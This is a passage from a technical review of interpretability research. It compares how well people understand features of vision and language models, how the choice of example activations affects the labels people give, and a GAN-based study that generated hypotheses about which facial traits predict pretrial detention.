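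In the second task, the volunteer described the feature in a short text and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then measured the descriptions' plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description fits the feature's top images. The researchers measured it with CLIP, a model that can compare text with images, as the similarity between the description and a small crop from each image, centred on the point where the feature fired most strongly. The chance level is 0.19, the average similarity between descriptions and crops from different features. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a model that compares sentences.

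After quality checks, the analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

| Model | Training | Localizability (× 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
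| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models of about the same size on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Small differences in plausibility matter because the scale is narrow. SigLIP's score is above the chance level of 0.19 by about three-quarters as much as ViT-B's. The smaller ViT-S also beat every foundation model, though it only barely beat CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability.

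### Sure of the wrong label

People's confidence in a label is a poor guide to whether others would choose the same one. Of the six models, people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, averaging 3.68 out of 5, but their descriptions agreed the least. Either many of the descriptions were wrong, or each person noticed a different part of what the feature encodes. Confidence was almost as high for ViT-B (3.61), but agreement was much higher. DINOv2 also ranked last on localizability and second to last on plausibility.

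The result is only suggestive. Average confidence varied little, from 3.38 to 3.68, and six models are too few to estimate its correlation with plausibility (0.34) or agreement (0.30) with any precision. Volunteers also rated their confidence only when describing features, so the comparison with localizability combines two different tasks.

In the nine-model study, Zimmermann and colleagues found that when people saw photographs, their more confident answers were more often correct for almost every model. When people saw synthetic images, this was true for at most two models. Confidence may help separate easy features from hard ones within a model and still mislead people about which model they understand better.

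This is a problem for studies that ask people only whether a feature seems interpretable. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students each spent about two hours answering that question with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". A model like DINOv2 could get high ratings even if no two people meant the same thing by "Yes".

### Focal features and capable models

Colin and colleagues looked for properties that could explain why people understood some models better than others. The best predictor was locality, meaning how far a feature's heat concentrates in a small part of the image. They measured it with

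H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where x lists the heat at each of the n pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. H is 0 if the heat is uniform and 1 if it is all on one pixel. For a four-pixel image with two equally hot pixels and two cold ones, H is 0.59. Average locality correlated with localizability at 0.91, with plausibility at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82. One explanation is that a small hot area tells people which part of the image to think about, whereas a feature that fires over a wide area leaves them guessing what its parts have in common.

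H ignores position, however, so two hot pixels in opposite corners give the same value as two side by side. When the researchers used a measure that is sensitive to grouping, the correlations were in the same direction, but only the correlation with agreement was significant.

The correlations are also calculated across six model averages, so they don't show that focal features are easier to understand than diffuse ones within the same model. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea on individual units, they found almost no relation between local contrast and people's accuracy, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.14 in every model. They used a different task and different axes, so both results can be correct. Locality is a promising way to choose features, but the evidence doesn't yet justify relying on it.

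The other predictor was whether a model groups things as people do at a coarse level, for example by treating a buffalo and a spider as more alike than either is to grass. On one dataset of human similarity judgements, this coarse agreement correlated with all three measures at about 0.85. On a second dataset, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.7 and not significant. Agreement with people about fine distinctions, such as those between two butterfly species, didn't predict interpretability, and neither did attention to the image regions that people attend to. The researchers tested about 30 correlations, so the p-values of around 0.03 for coarse similarity are weak evidence.

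The study found that better performance didn't predict better interpretability. None of the correlations between interpretability and performance on image classification, segmentation or the grouping of image parts into objects was significant. But with six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant, so these results don't establish Colin and colleagues' conclusion that capability and interpretability are largely independent. All six correlations with classification and segmentation were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, which is compatible with more capable models being harder to understand.

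When Zimmermann and colleagues ran their image-similarity program on 835 models, they did find that models that classified images better tended to have less interpretable units. But the program imitates the two-image task, including the elimination shortcut, so it may also rank some models wrongly. Neither study gives reason to expect that people will find more capable models easier to understand.

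### Stand-ins for the truth

Nobody knows for certain where a feature fires or what it means, so Colin and colleagues had to score people against other models' outputs. For the click task, they scored people's clicks against the RISE heatmap, then rescored them with HSIC, an independent method for making heatmaps.

| Model | Localizability with RISE | Localizability with HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
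| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

Some drop is natural, since the volunteers had learned from RISE heatmaps. But the order of the models changes too, with ViT-S falling below CLIP and DINOv3, and SigLIP replacing DINOv2 in last place. ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrinks from 6.3 points to 1.4. Colin and colleagues say that the broad order survives, but the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.71 with a p-value of 0.11. The click task therefore only modestly supports the claim that people understand foundation models less well. DINOv2's last place on agreement doesn't depend on scoring against either heatmap.

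A volunteer might also do well by ignoring the nine examples and clicking on the main object. The researchers chose features that contributed to classifying an image, and many of these probably fire on or near that object. They didn't run the click task without examples, so there is no baseline for guessing like the 60% in the experiment with covered photographs. If the models trained on labelled images have more features that fire on the main object, part of their lead could come from guessing.

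The choice of text-image model mattered less. Colin and colleagues rescored the descriptions with six alternatives to CLIP, and each time ViT-S and ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models, with SigLIP last. These scorers may still miss some of the same details. In one example, CLIP rated "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" as equally similar to whole images, and the more specific description scored higher only on the crops.

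A more basic limit is that plausibility compares a label with the same top images that the person who wrote it had just seen, so it tests only whether the label fits those examples. Agreement has the same limit, because people who see the same unrepresentative images can agree on the same mistake. The click task uses a new image, but it doesn't use the label or test whether the feature fires in that image at all.

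In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen people to describe two SAE features from their top images and then predict how strongly each feature would fire in other images. Most found suitable labels, "branches" for one feature and "water" for the other. Prediction was harder, with the correlation between predicted and actual strength averaging 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water and varying widely between people. A language model that saw only written captions of the image patches did better, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.88.

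The survey covered two features, far too few for general conclusions, but it included a check that the click task lacks. The feature didn't fire anywhere in six of the 20 test images. Only seven of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all of these six, and those seven people had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

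## Which part of the axis to show

The volunteers in the image studies saw examples from the very ends of an axis, and their accuracy fell steeply on new images from only slightly further in. For language models, van der Ben and colleagues describe the ten highest-scoring texts as the standard choice for writing a label. Researchers could instead sample from both ends or the whole range, and this choice matters because different parts of the same axis can support different labels.

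### A bias that the top images hid

In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small classifier to recognise white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. They biased the training images so that about 60% of the shapes were in their expected position (squares on the left, ovals in the middle, hearts on the right), compared with a third in unbiased data. The axis was the classifier's logit, or raw class score, for "square". The researchers therefore knew its label from the start and wanted to see what else it encoded.

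The six highest-scoring images were all large squares, with no apparent tendency to be on the left. The researchers then picked six images at random from around a score of zero, the classifier's decision boundary. Three showed non-square shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and the other two showed squares elsewhere. A viewer might suspect that position affects the score after seeing these images, but not after seeing the top six.

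The middle of the axis can be informative because it can contain images whose features conflict. Suppose a square adds 1 to the score and any other shape subtracts 1, while being on the left adds 1 and being elsewhere subtracts 1. Squares on the left score 2, and other shapes elsewhere score −2. Squares elsewhere and other shapes on the left, where shape and position disagree, score 0. This sum would also put squares on the left at the top, but the study didn't find them there, so position may matter less once a shape is clearly a square.

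The researchers knew about the bias because they had created it. They did not test whether somebody who didn't know would notice it in six images.

### Repairing a face classifier

O'Mahony and colleagues then studied a classifier that predicts whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, are blonde. In the training images, 24% of the women are blonde but only 2% of the men, so the classifier can use feminine features as a shortcut. The researchers used mid-range faces to find and weaken this shortcut, but they did not repeat the comparison between top and mid-range examples that they had made with the shapes.

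For each of the two outputs, "blonde" and "non-blonde", they took the 2,000 faces with scores nearest zero. This gave 3,839 different images, which made up 2.4% of the training set but included 55% of the classifier's errors. They used another model to check whether each person was blonde and discarded 1,679 images where its output differed from the dataset's label. They then grouped the remaining images into three clusters by their activations in the second-to-last layer and looked at 50 images from each.

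One cluster had strange lighting and other oddities, and another showed women with hair between blonde and brown. The researchers thought a classifier could reasonably be unsure about both. The last cluster showed clearly blonde people with features such as short hair or a large chin, many of them men. The researchers retrained only the classifier's final layer, using images from this cluster and some randomly chosen ones.

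The researchers measured accuracy separately for blonde and non-blonde men and women. Accuracy in the worst of these four groups rose from 47.8% to 85.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%. Restricting the search to the middle seems to have mattered. When the researchers clustered all the training images, they found no cluster that showed the bias, and an earlier method that also clusters all the images reached only 53.7% in the worst group. Which cluster a person chose also mattered, since retraining on the women with in-between hair colours didn't help.

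This is good evidence that mid-range images can be useful, but weaker evidence that people can use them to discover an unknown bias. CelebA's bias was already well known, and the researchers increased the number of clusters until a pattern appeared. They also didn't try the same procedure on the highest-scoring faces.

The middle of a classifier's output range is also special, because the predicted class changes at zero. A neuron or principal component may have no such boundary, and its mid-range images may lack whatever the axis encodes. Colin and colleagues relied on this when they used mid-ranked images as an almost uninformative control for their volunteers.

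### Reliable signals in the tail

Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *SuperActivators*. They studied how well an axis can detect a known concept, such as "person" in a photograph or "joy" in a comment. Their models compute an activation for every token (a word fragment in a text or a patch of an image). They had labels for which tokens expressed the concept, and compared those tokens' scores with scores from inputs without the concept.

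The two sets of scores overlapped heavily. Many tokens that expressed the concept scored no higher than unrelated ones, but a small group scored far higher, and most inputs with the concept had at least one such token. So the researchers set a threshold at the top share δ of the scores of concept tokens,

τ = Q₁₋δ(scores of tokens that express the concept)

where Q₁₋δ is the score that a share 1 − δ of those tokens fall below. They predicted that an input contained the concept if its highest-scoring token reached τ.

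F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and is 1 for perfect detection. For one Llama model, the rule reached an F1 of 0.83 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, while the best alternative, asking the model directly whether the concept was present, reached 0.69. On a dataset of sarcastic text, the rule's F1 was 0.87, against 0.74 for the best alternative. On comments labelled with emotions, it was only 0.46, against 0.37, so the strongest scores are not reliable for every concept.

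In a later version of the paper, detection for most concepts was best when only the top 5–10% of concept tokens passed the threshold. Fixing this share at 10% beat the best alternative on seven of eight datasets. But sparse autoencoder features gave similar results wherever the researchers set the threshold. The researchers suggest that training has already removed much of the weak activity from these features.

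The preference for a high threshold comes partly from the detection rule, which counts a single high-scoring token as a detection. Suppose an image has 256 patches that pass or fail the threshold independently. If 2% of unrelated patches pass, an image without the concept has a 99% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of a false alarm. If only 0.01% pass, the chance falls to 2.5%. This stricter threshold would still catch most true cases. If 20 patches show the concept and each has a 10% chance of passing, at least one passes 88% of the time. Real patches are not independent, but the rule still works better with a strict threshold, even when weaker scores contain useful information.

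### Detecting a concept and describing an axis

The two studies can both be right because they have different aims. Goldberg and colleagues start with a concept and want to know whether it is present, while O'Mahony and colleagues want to know everything that affects a score, including things that shouldn't.

In one of Goldberg and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the axis for "person" is active on the dog. Someone who wants to detect people would treat this as noise, which a high threshold may remove, but it is useful to someone describing the axis because it shows that the axis responds to something dogs and people share.

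The reliable tail also contains far more examples than a typical display. If 1% of a million tokens express a concept, the top 10% of those are 1,000 tokens. The ten highest are only 1% of this group and may all come from one narrow subtype. Goldberg and colleagues' results therefore support showing examples from throughout the strong range, but provide little evidence about the top ten in particular.

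The examples at the top of an axis can be less pure than those nearer the middle. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examines one Llama neuron on news articles about science and technology. Texts near the neuron's average activation contained core technical vocabulary, while those near the upper boundary also included business terms such as "subscription plans". Someone who saw only the strongest texts might have chosen a vaguer label, though this is a single illustrative neuron.

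### From the strongest activations to the weakest

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested each part of the range separately, using SAE features from a small language model and no written labels. Each trial showed five short texts. Four activated the feature with strengths from the same decile (one of ten equal groups, sorted by strength), and the fifth didn't activate it. The task was to find the fifth text, and guessing would be right 20% of the time.

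The human raters were the researchers themselves. They found the intruder in 65% of trials across 56 features, and in 78% when the examples came from the highest deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Accuracy fell towards the lowest decile but stayed well above chance. For the features that were easiest overall, it stayed above 75% even in the lowest decile.

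To see whether strong and weak examples mean the same thing, Paulo and Belrose changed the task so that all five texts activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the language model doing this version, Llama 3.1 70B, should have picked the intruder about 20% of the time. It did so 51% of the time when the other four texts came from the strongest decile and the intruder from the weakest. So weak examples often differ from strong ones in a way the model could notice, though they were harder to spot than texts that didn't activate the feature.

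In the reverse test, with four weak examples and one strong one, Llama found the intruder only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the strong example is the clearest instance of whatever the five texts share, so Llama picked a weak one as the odd one out. Viewers can form a clear idea from strong examples and see that some weak ones don't fit it, but weak examples don't make the idea clear enough for them to recognise a strong one as different.

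The choice of examples has a similar effect on written labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a language model wrote labels for more than 500 SAE features from different samples of examples. Labels from the top examples were concise and specific, and better for ruling out texts that didn't activate the feature. But they missed many weaker activations and were less accurate on average than labels from random examples or from all ten deciles. Some labels from the broader samples, however, were too vague to be useful.

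### Bottom images and reconstructions

A display can also show what an axis does not respond to. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) compared several displays for SAE features from two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They used two bird datasets, one car dataset, and ImageNet. For each combination of dataset and model, they sampled 1,000 features and five pairs of new images per feature.

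The only judge was a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra. Given a display, it predicted which image in a new pair would activate the feature more. The two images were similar overall, but one activated the feature less than 15% as strongly as the other. This is harder than the volunteers' two-image task, because the volunteers' images came from opposite extremes.

Some displays included reconstructions, which are generated versions of a top image with the feature amplified or suppressed. The researchers changed the activation h of each patch where the feature was strong to

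h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

where z is the feature's strength in that patch, w is its direction, and γ sets the change. A γ of 0 removes the feature and a γ of 2 doubles it. A separate decoder then turned the changed activations into an image. Generated pairs also appear in the study of judges' decisions, where people had to name the difference.

| What the judge saw | Birds (NABirds), DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | Average of all eight combinations |
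|---|---|---|---|
| Written label based on top images | 62.8% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
| Top images, bottom images and reconstructions | 74.8% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

Bottom images helped most, adding about five points to the average. For a sparse feature, these are images in which it is weak or absent, so they take almost no effort to find. Reconstructions added about one point, and on ImageNet with DINOv3 they lowered accuracy whether or not the judge saw bottom images. In all eight combinations, the judge also did better with top images than with a written label based on them. The same language model had written the label, but some of what it could see in the images was lost when it put the pattern into words.

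Part of the gain from bottom images could come from the elimination shortcut that Colin and colleagues measured in people. Matching the two new images makes the shortcut harder to use, but the researchers didn't test a display with only bottom images, which would have measured the shortcut's effect.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. For 5,000 independent pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 0.65 points, but pairs that share a feature are not independent, so the true error is probably larger. In two follow-up experiments on 200 bird features each, showing only the top images gave accuracies of 70.6% and 63.4%. Unless the set-ups differed in some other way, results depend considerably on which features are sampled.

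The reconstructions may have helped so little because they often failed to show the intended change. When Gu and colleagues ran the reconstructed images back through the model, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Still, a reconstruction can sometimes help choose between interpretations that all fit the real photographs. The top images for one bird feature suggested pale tail feathers, but also a prominent tail or a bird in flight. Amplifying the feature made the tail whiter, which favoured the pale feathers.

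### Are extreme examples unrepresentative?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues on philosophical grounds against labelling a unit from the input that activates it most, because that input isn't representative of the unit. His objection concerns synthetic images, which change with the random starting point and the exact objective, and can suggest different concepts each time. He also notes that people tend to look for human concepts in ambiguous images. He holds that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and plays that concept's role in the model's predictions.

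Part of this objection doesn't apply to top examples from a dataset, because they are real inputs and don't depend on a random start. But they are still selected for being unusual. If a feature's nonzero scores fall off exponentially, the top 1% of active inputs supply 0.01 × (1 + ln 100), or 5.6%, of the feature's total activity, and the top 10% supply only about a third.

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes how to build a network in which a unit's highest-scoring natural images are unrelated to what it usually responds to. So top examples can't guarantee a correct label, but the paper doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a unit.

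*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) gives a rough comparison for image classifiers. It reports that about 85% of 128 neurons inspected over their full range responded to unrelated concepts, whereas an earlier study had found unrelated concepts in the highest range of 31% of neurons. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a neuron inspected over its full range must have related labels in every range and so has more chances to fail. Some lower ranges also got the same default labels as random activations, which suggests that those ranges had no particular meaning.

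Freiesleben's objection is therefore right about coverage, since for many axes the top examples don't show what happens lower down. Top examples are still informative. Paulo and Belrose found them the easiest to understand, and in Gu and colleagues' benchmark they helped to predict new images that were less extreme. But a viewer who sees only the top can't tell whether the axis is one of the minority that keep their meaning lower down.

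Sampling the whole range also doesn't show what a model uses an axis for, which is the second part of Freiesleben's definition. Testing that requires an intervention.

### A display that samples every band

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives examples from lower bands. The texts that activate one feature most strongly are about nuclear weapons, but in a lower band it is active on texts about sending troops to Afghanistan and about an attack. Another feature is active on "shuttle" in a text that isn't about space, and on "Enterprise" when it means the aircraft carrier rather than the Space Shuttle.

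*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds such a display from up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero strengths. The invented display below is similar, with five examples per band for a feature like the shuttle one.

| Band | Average score | Two of the five examples | Fit the label "Space Shuttle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 7.5 | Atlantis docked with the space station. / The shuttle crew prepared for re-entry. | 5 of 5 |
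| Strongest quarter | 4.0 | Shuttle engineers found a cracked tile. / A probe entered orbit around Mars. | 4 of 5 |
| Second quarter | 1.5 | Discovery's astronauts returned to Earth. / The airport shuttle was late. | 2 of 5 |
| Third quarter | 0.7 | The shuttle programme ended in 2011. / The carrier Enterprise left port. | 1 of 5 |
| Weakest quarter | 0.2 | Buses will replace trains on Sunday. / The ferry sails twice a day. | 0 of 5 |

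Somebody who saw only the top five would write "Space Shuttle" and have no reason to doubt it. Across the four quarters, however, the label fits an estimated (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0) / 4, or 35%, of the texts that activate the feature. Weighting each quarter by its average score gives

(4.0 × 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0) / (4.0 + 1.5 + 0.7 + 0.2) = 0.62

so the label accounts for about 62% of the feature's total activity. With five examples per band, either figure could easily be wrong by fifteen points.

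The label "transport" would fit more of the weak examples, but it would wrongly predict that a text about buses scores as high as one about a shuttle launch. A better label indicates which topics score higher: "the Space Shuttle, and more weakly other spacecraft, things that share its names, and perhaps transport in general".

The last part of that label, "transport in general", is the least certain, and new texts can test it. Some of these texts should activate a similar feature but not this one, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also recommends for a harder test. If several texts about trams and cyclists score zero, the viewer should drop that part of the label and treat the bus and the ferry as noise.

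## Naming what a model of judges' decisions sees in mug shots

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a neural network to predict from a mug shot whether an American judge would jail the defendant before trial. They then asked members of the public to work out what the network was responding to. The study relies entirely on generated images, which added little in Gu and colleagues' benchmark. It is unusually thorough because different people proposed the label, sorted the proposals and tested the result.

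The photographs came from 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, between 2017 and early 2020. Judges detained a little under a quarter of the defendants. The network rates a randomly chosen detained defendant as higher risk than a randomly chosen released one 62.5% of the time. A combined model that also uses the charge, criminal record, age and sex does so 78.0% of the time. The face therefore helps predict the judge's decision, but only weakly.

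The score is the predicted risk. The output of such a classifier normally depends on a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so ranking defendants by risk ranks them along a learned axis. As with O'Mahony and colleagues' "square" axis, people know from the start what the axis predicts. They still have to find out what in a face moves a defendant along it.

### Why two real mug shots are hard to compare

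Ludwig and Mullainathan decided against showing real photographs with high and low predicted risk, like the top and bottom images in the tests on image classifiers, because any two real faces differ in many ways that have nothing to do with detention. They illustrate the problem with an imaginary world in which each case has many yes-or-no features and only one determines the outcome.

Suppose there are 1,000 such features, independent and equally common. A detained and a released defendant will differ on the feature that matters and on about half of the other 999, so a viewer has some 500 wrong explanations to choose from. A wrong explanation survives another pair only if its feature differs again in the same direction, which happens a quarter of the time. After n pairs, the expected number of wrong explanations is

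999 × ½ × (¼)ⁿ⁻¹

This falls below one after six pairs. But nobody can keep track of 1,000 features, and the network's real predictions depend on many features at once.

When people tried to guess which of two real defendants a judge had detained, they were right only 51.4% of the time. The two defendants were always of the same sex, race and five-year age group.

### Changing a face without destroying it

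The alternative is to change one face until its predicted risk rises. A network's gradient gives the small change to each pixel that would raise the prediction fastest, so one could apply these changes step by step. When Ludwig and Mullainathan tried this with a network that predicts age, the predicted age changed, but the image no longer looked like a face.

This happens because almost no combination of pixel values forms a face. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 pixels that can vary separately, and real faces occupy a tiny, curved region of the space of possible images. Even the pixel-by-pixel average of two faces doesn't look like a real face. The gradient contains no information about where the region of faces lies, so following it soon leads out of that region.

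The researchers therefore trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the mug shots. A GAN has two parts that train against each other. A generator makes synthetic images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The finished generator, G, turns a list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into a realistic face G(z). In outline, each step towards higher risk is

z ← z + η ∇m(G(z))

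where m is the predicted risk, η is the step size, and the gradient ∇ is with respect to z instead of the pixels. Every point on the path is now an image that the generator can produce. Pixel changes that it can't produce drop out.

The program recalculates the direction at each of several hundred steps, and the direction depends on the face, so the path isn't a fixed line as it would be in steering. Suppose a latent space has only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the risk is 0.2 + 0.1z₁z₂. The faces (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a risk of 0.2. The gradient is 0.1(z₂, z₁), so the first face's risk rises fastest by increasing z₂ and the second's by increasing z₁. People who look at many pairs are therefore looking for something the changes have in common, which may not exist.

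In one published example, the two versions of a face have predicted risks of 13% and 41%. Among real defendants, the quarter with the lowest predicted risk averages 12.7% and the quarter with the highest averages 33.2%. This pair thus covers most of the range of real mug shots and goes somewhat beyond its typical upper end.

### Guessing with feedback, then finding words

Ludwig and Mullainathan first tested the procedure on age, where they knew the answer. They told participants that the two images in each pair differed in a hidden feature, asked which image had more of it, and gave the right answer after every guess. After ten practice pairs, people chose the older face 97.8% of the time. When they were asked to describe the difference, 81.5% of their answers mentioned age or hair colour. So people can recover a feature from generated pairs when it is easy to see and they already have a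 word for it.

For detention risk, 54 people each saw 50 pairs of mug shots from a bank of 100 pairs and were paid for correct guesses. They started close to chance, improved by more than ten percentage points after 20 pairs, and reached 67% accuracy after 30. Feedback on their guesses let them test their ideas before they had to name anything, which none of the image studies described earlier offered.

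Ludwig and Mullainathan compare this 67% with the 51.4% for real mug shots and conclude that generated pairs make the relevant differences easier to see. That may be true, but the comparison is unfair because the right answer was the judge's decision for real photographs and the network's prediction for generated pairs. The network would get only 62.5% on random pairs of detained and released defendants, and probably less on pairs matched for sex, race and age. A fair comparison would use real photographs with high and low predicted risk, a display the researchers mention and reject.

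Participants then described the differences in their own words. Common words included "shaved", "cleaner", "length", "shorter", "moustache" and "scruffy". Three research assistants who didn't know the study's findings created categories for the descriptions, and a description counted towards a category if at least two of them put it there. When one assistant put a description in a category, another did the same 60% of the time, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Nearly 40% of participants gave a description that fell under "well-groomed".

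The researchers used outsiders because they might have projected their own ideas onto the pairs, as people do with ink blots. They call this the Rorschach test problem. Agreement among outsiders makes projection less likely, but the outsiders might have agreed because they saw the same unusual pairs. To check, the researchers looked at participants who had at most 21 pairs in common with somebody who named grooming, and found that 31% of them named it too, compared with 35% of all participants. This is only mildly reassuring, because two random selections of 50 pairs from 100 have 25 in common on average, so even these participants had seen many of the same pairs.

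The article also reports no control like the random directions in BERT, in which people would compare pairs of faces that differ along an arbitrary path through the generator's latent space. People might have found a nameable difference in those pairs too, so the case for the label depends on the next test.

### Scoring real photographs for the label

In a held-out test of the label, another 343 people, who had not seen the generated pairs, rated more than 32,000 real mug shots on a nine-point scale from badly to well groomed. If the label were wrong, these ratings should have had no relation to the network's predictions.

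The label passed, but the ratings were only weakly related to the model's predictions. Defendants rated one standard deviation higher had a predicted risk 1.74 percentage points lower, and the ratings explained 2.5% of the variation in the predictions (R² = 0.0247).

Part of the weakness lies in the ratings. Two people's ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14, so they hardly agreed on who was well groomed. Averaging helps. With k ratings per photograph and a correlation r between raters, the reliability of the average is

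kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The photographs in this test had 10.8 ratings each on average, which gives a reliability of about 0.64. If the raters' errors were independent, perfect ratings would raise the R² to about 0.04 (0.0247 / 0.64), so grooming would still not be a major part of what the network responds to.

Another label, "clean-shaven", might fit the network's predictions as well as "well-groomed" does, since several of the most common words are about facial hair and 79% of the defendants were men. People probably rate shaven men as better groomed on average, in which case the test would confirm either label. Ratings of facial hair could help separate the two, but the article's controls don't include any.

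### Removing the first label and searching again

Grooming left most of the predictions unexplained, so Ludwig and Mullainathan looked for another label. They needed new pairs that differed in risk but not in grooming. One approach would be to remove from each step the part that changes grooming:

g′ = g − [(g · u) / (u · u)] u

Here g is the gradient for risk and u is the gradient for grooming. Nobody had rated the synthetic faces, so u would have to come from another network that predicts grooming. That network was off by an average of 0.63 points on the nine-point scale. Its errors would build up over hundreds of steps instead of cancelling out, because moving towards higher risk tends to change grooming in one direction.

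The researchers instead matched each detained defendant with a released one who had the same grooming rating and skin tone, which is also correlated with grooming, and trained a new network on the matched cases. Suppose, for example, that judges detain 30 of 100 untidy defendants and 15 of 100 tidy ones. Matching keeps 30 detained and 30 released untidy defendants, along with 15 detained and 15 released tidy ones. The detention rate is now 50% in both groups, so grooming no longer helps predict detention.

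Despite the matching, some of the new pairs still differed slightly in grooming and perhaps age. Noisy ratings are a likely reason. The training photographs averaged only 3.2 ratings each, which by the formula above gives a reliability of about 0.34. If the researchers matched on these ratings directly, many matched defendants would have differed in how well-groomed they really looked.

The new pairs still produced a different label. Among 52 new participants, common words were "wider", "rounded", "jaw" and "big", and about 22% of comments fell under the label "heavy-faced". New raters again scored real photographs, this time for how heavy-faced the defendants looked. Defendants one standard deviation higher on this scale had a predicted risk 2.17 points lower, and the ratings explained 3.84% of the variation in the original network's predictions.

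"Heavy-faced" therefore explains more than "well-groomed" does, although a smaller share of the descriptions mentioned it. How many people name a feature depends partly on how easy it is to notice and describe, so that number is a poor measure of how much the feature affects the model's predictions.

### How much the labels explain

The regressions show separately whether a label fits the network's predictions and whether it fits judges' actual decisions. The known features in this table are sex, age, race, skin tone, and ratings of attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness.

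| Used to explain the outcome | R² for the network's predictions | R² for judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Heavy-faced | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Both labels | 0.060 | 0.006 |
| Known features | 0.220 | 0.016 |
| Both labels, known features and people's guesses | 0.273 | 0.022 |
| The network's prediction alone | (not applicable) | 0.033 |

All the named features together explain 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Sex alone explains 19.5%. Adding the two new labels to the other named features raises the total by five percentage points, and they are the most important named features after sex.

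Some of the unnamed part helps predict judges' decisions, though some may be noise that has nothing to do with judges. When Ludwig and Mullainathan added the network's prediction to all the named features, the R² for judges' decisions rose from 0.022 to 0.039. That increase is about half of what the prediction explains on its own, so people had named at most about half of the network's useful signal.

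The R² values for judges are tiny, but an R² can be small even when an effect matters. If a change of one standard deviation in a feature moves the detention rate by b, and a share p of defendants is detained, then

R² ≈ b² / [p(1 − p)]

For grooming, b is 0.020 and p is 0.233, which gives 0.002. Judges detained the worst-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the best-groomed quarter. They detained the quarter with the heaviest faces 7 points less often than the quarter with the least heavy faces. People arrested for violent crimes were only 4.8 points more likely to be detained than those arrested for other crimes.

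The evidence for a link with judges' decisions is stronger for "heavy-faced" than for "well-groomed". The coefficient for "heavy-faced" hardly changes when the regression includes all the other features, moving from −0.0234 to −0.0218. The coefficient for "well-groomed" shrinks by about half, from −0.0198 to −0.0100, and is then only borderline significant, with a standard error of 0.0051. Part of its apparent link with judges' decisions may come from other impressions, such as competence.

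Overfitting is less of a worry than in most studies of this kind. The researchers set aside 19,009 arrests and did not use them until the journal had accepted the article. Repeating the analysis on those arrests gave qualitatively similar results.

The labels also seem to be new to people who know the courts. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, and race was the only aspect of appearance anyone mentioned. After looking at pairs of mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. They guessed who had been detained about as accurately as the network did, but used largely different information. These comparisons are rough because they are based on 360 guesses in all.

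### From correlation to cause

These regressions don't show that grooming or a heavy face causes a judge to release somebody. Both could correlate with something else the judge sees. Ludwig and Mullainathan checked several candidates, including signs of drug use, mental illness and poverty, and both labels still correlated with detention. They also ran an experiment in which ordinary people played the judge. They randomly varied the charge and criminal record, and used the generator to change how well-groomed or heavy-faced synthetic defendants looked.

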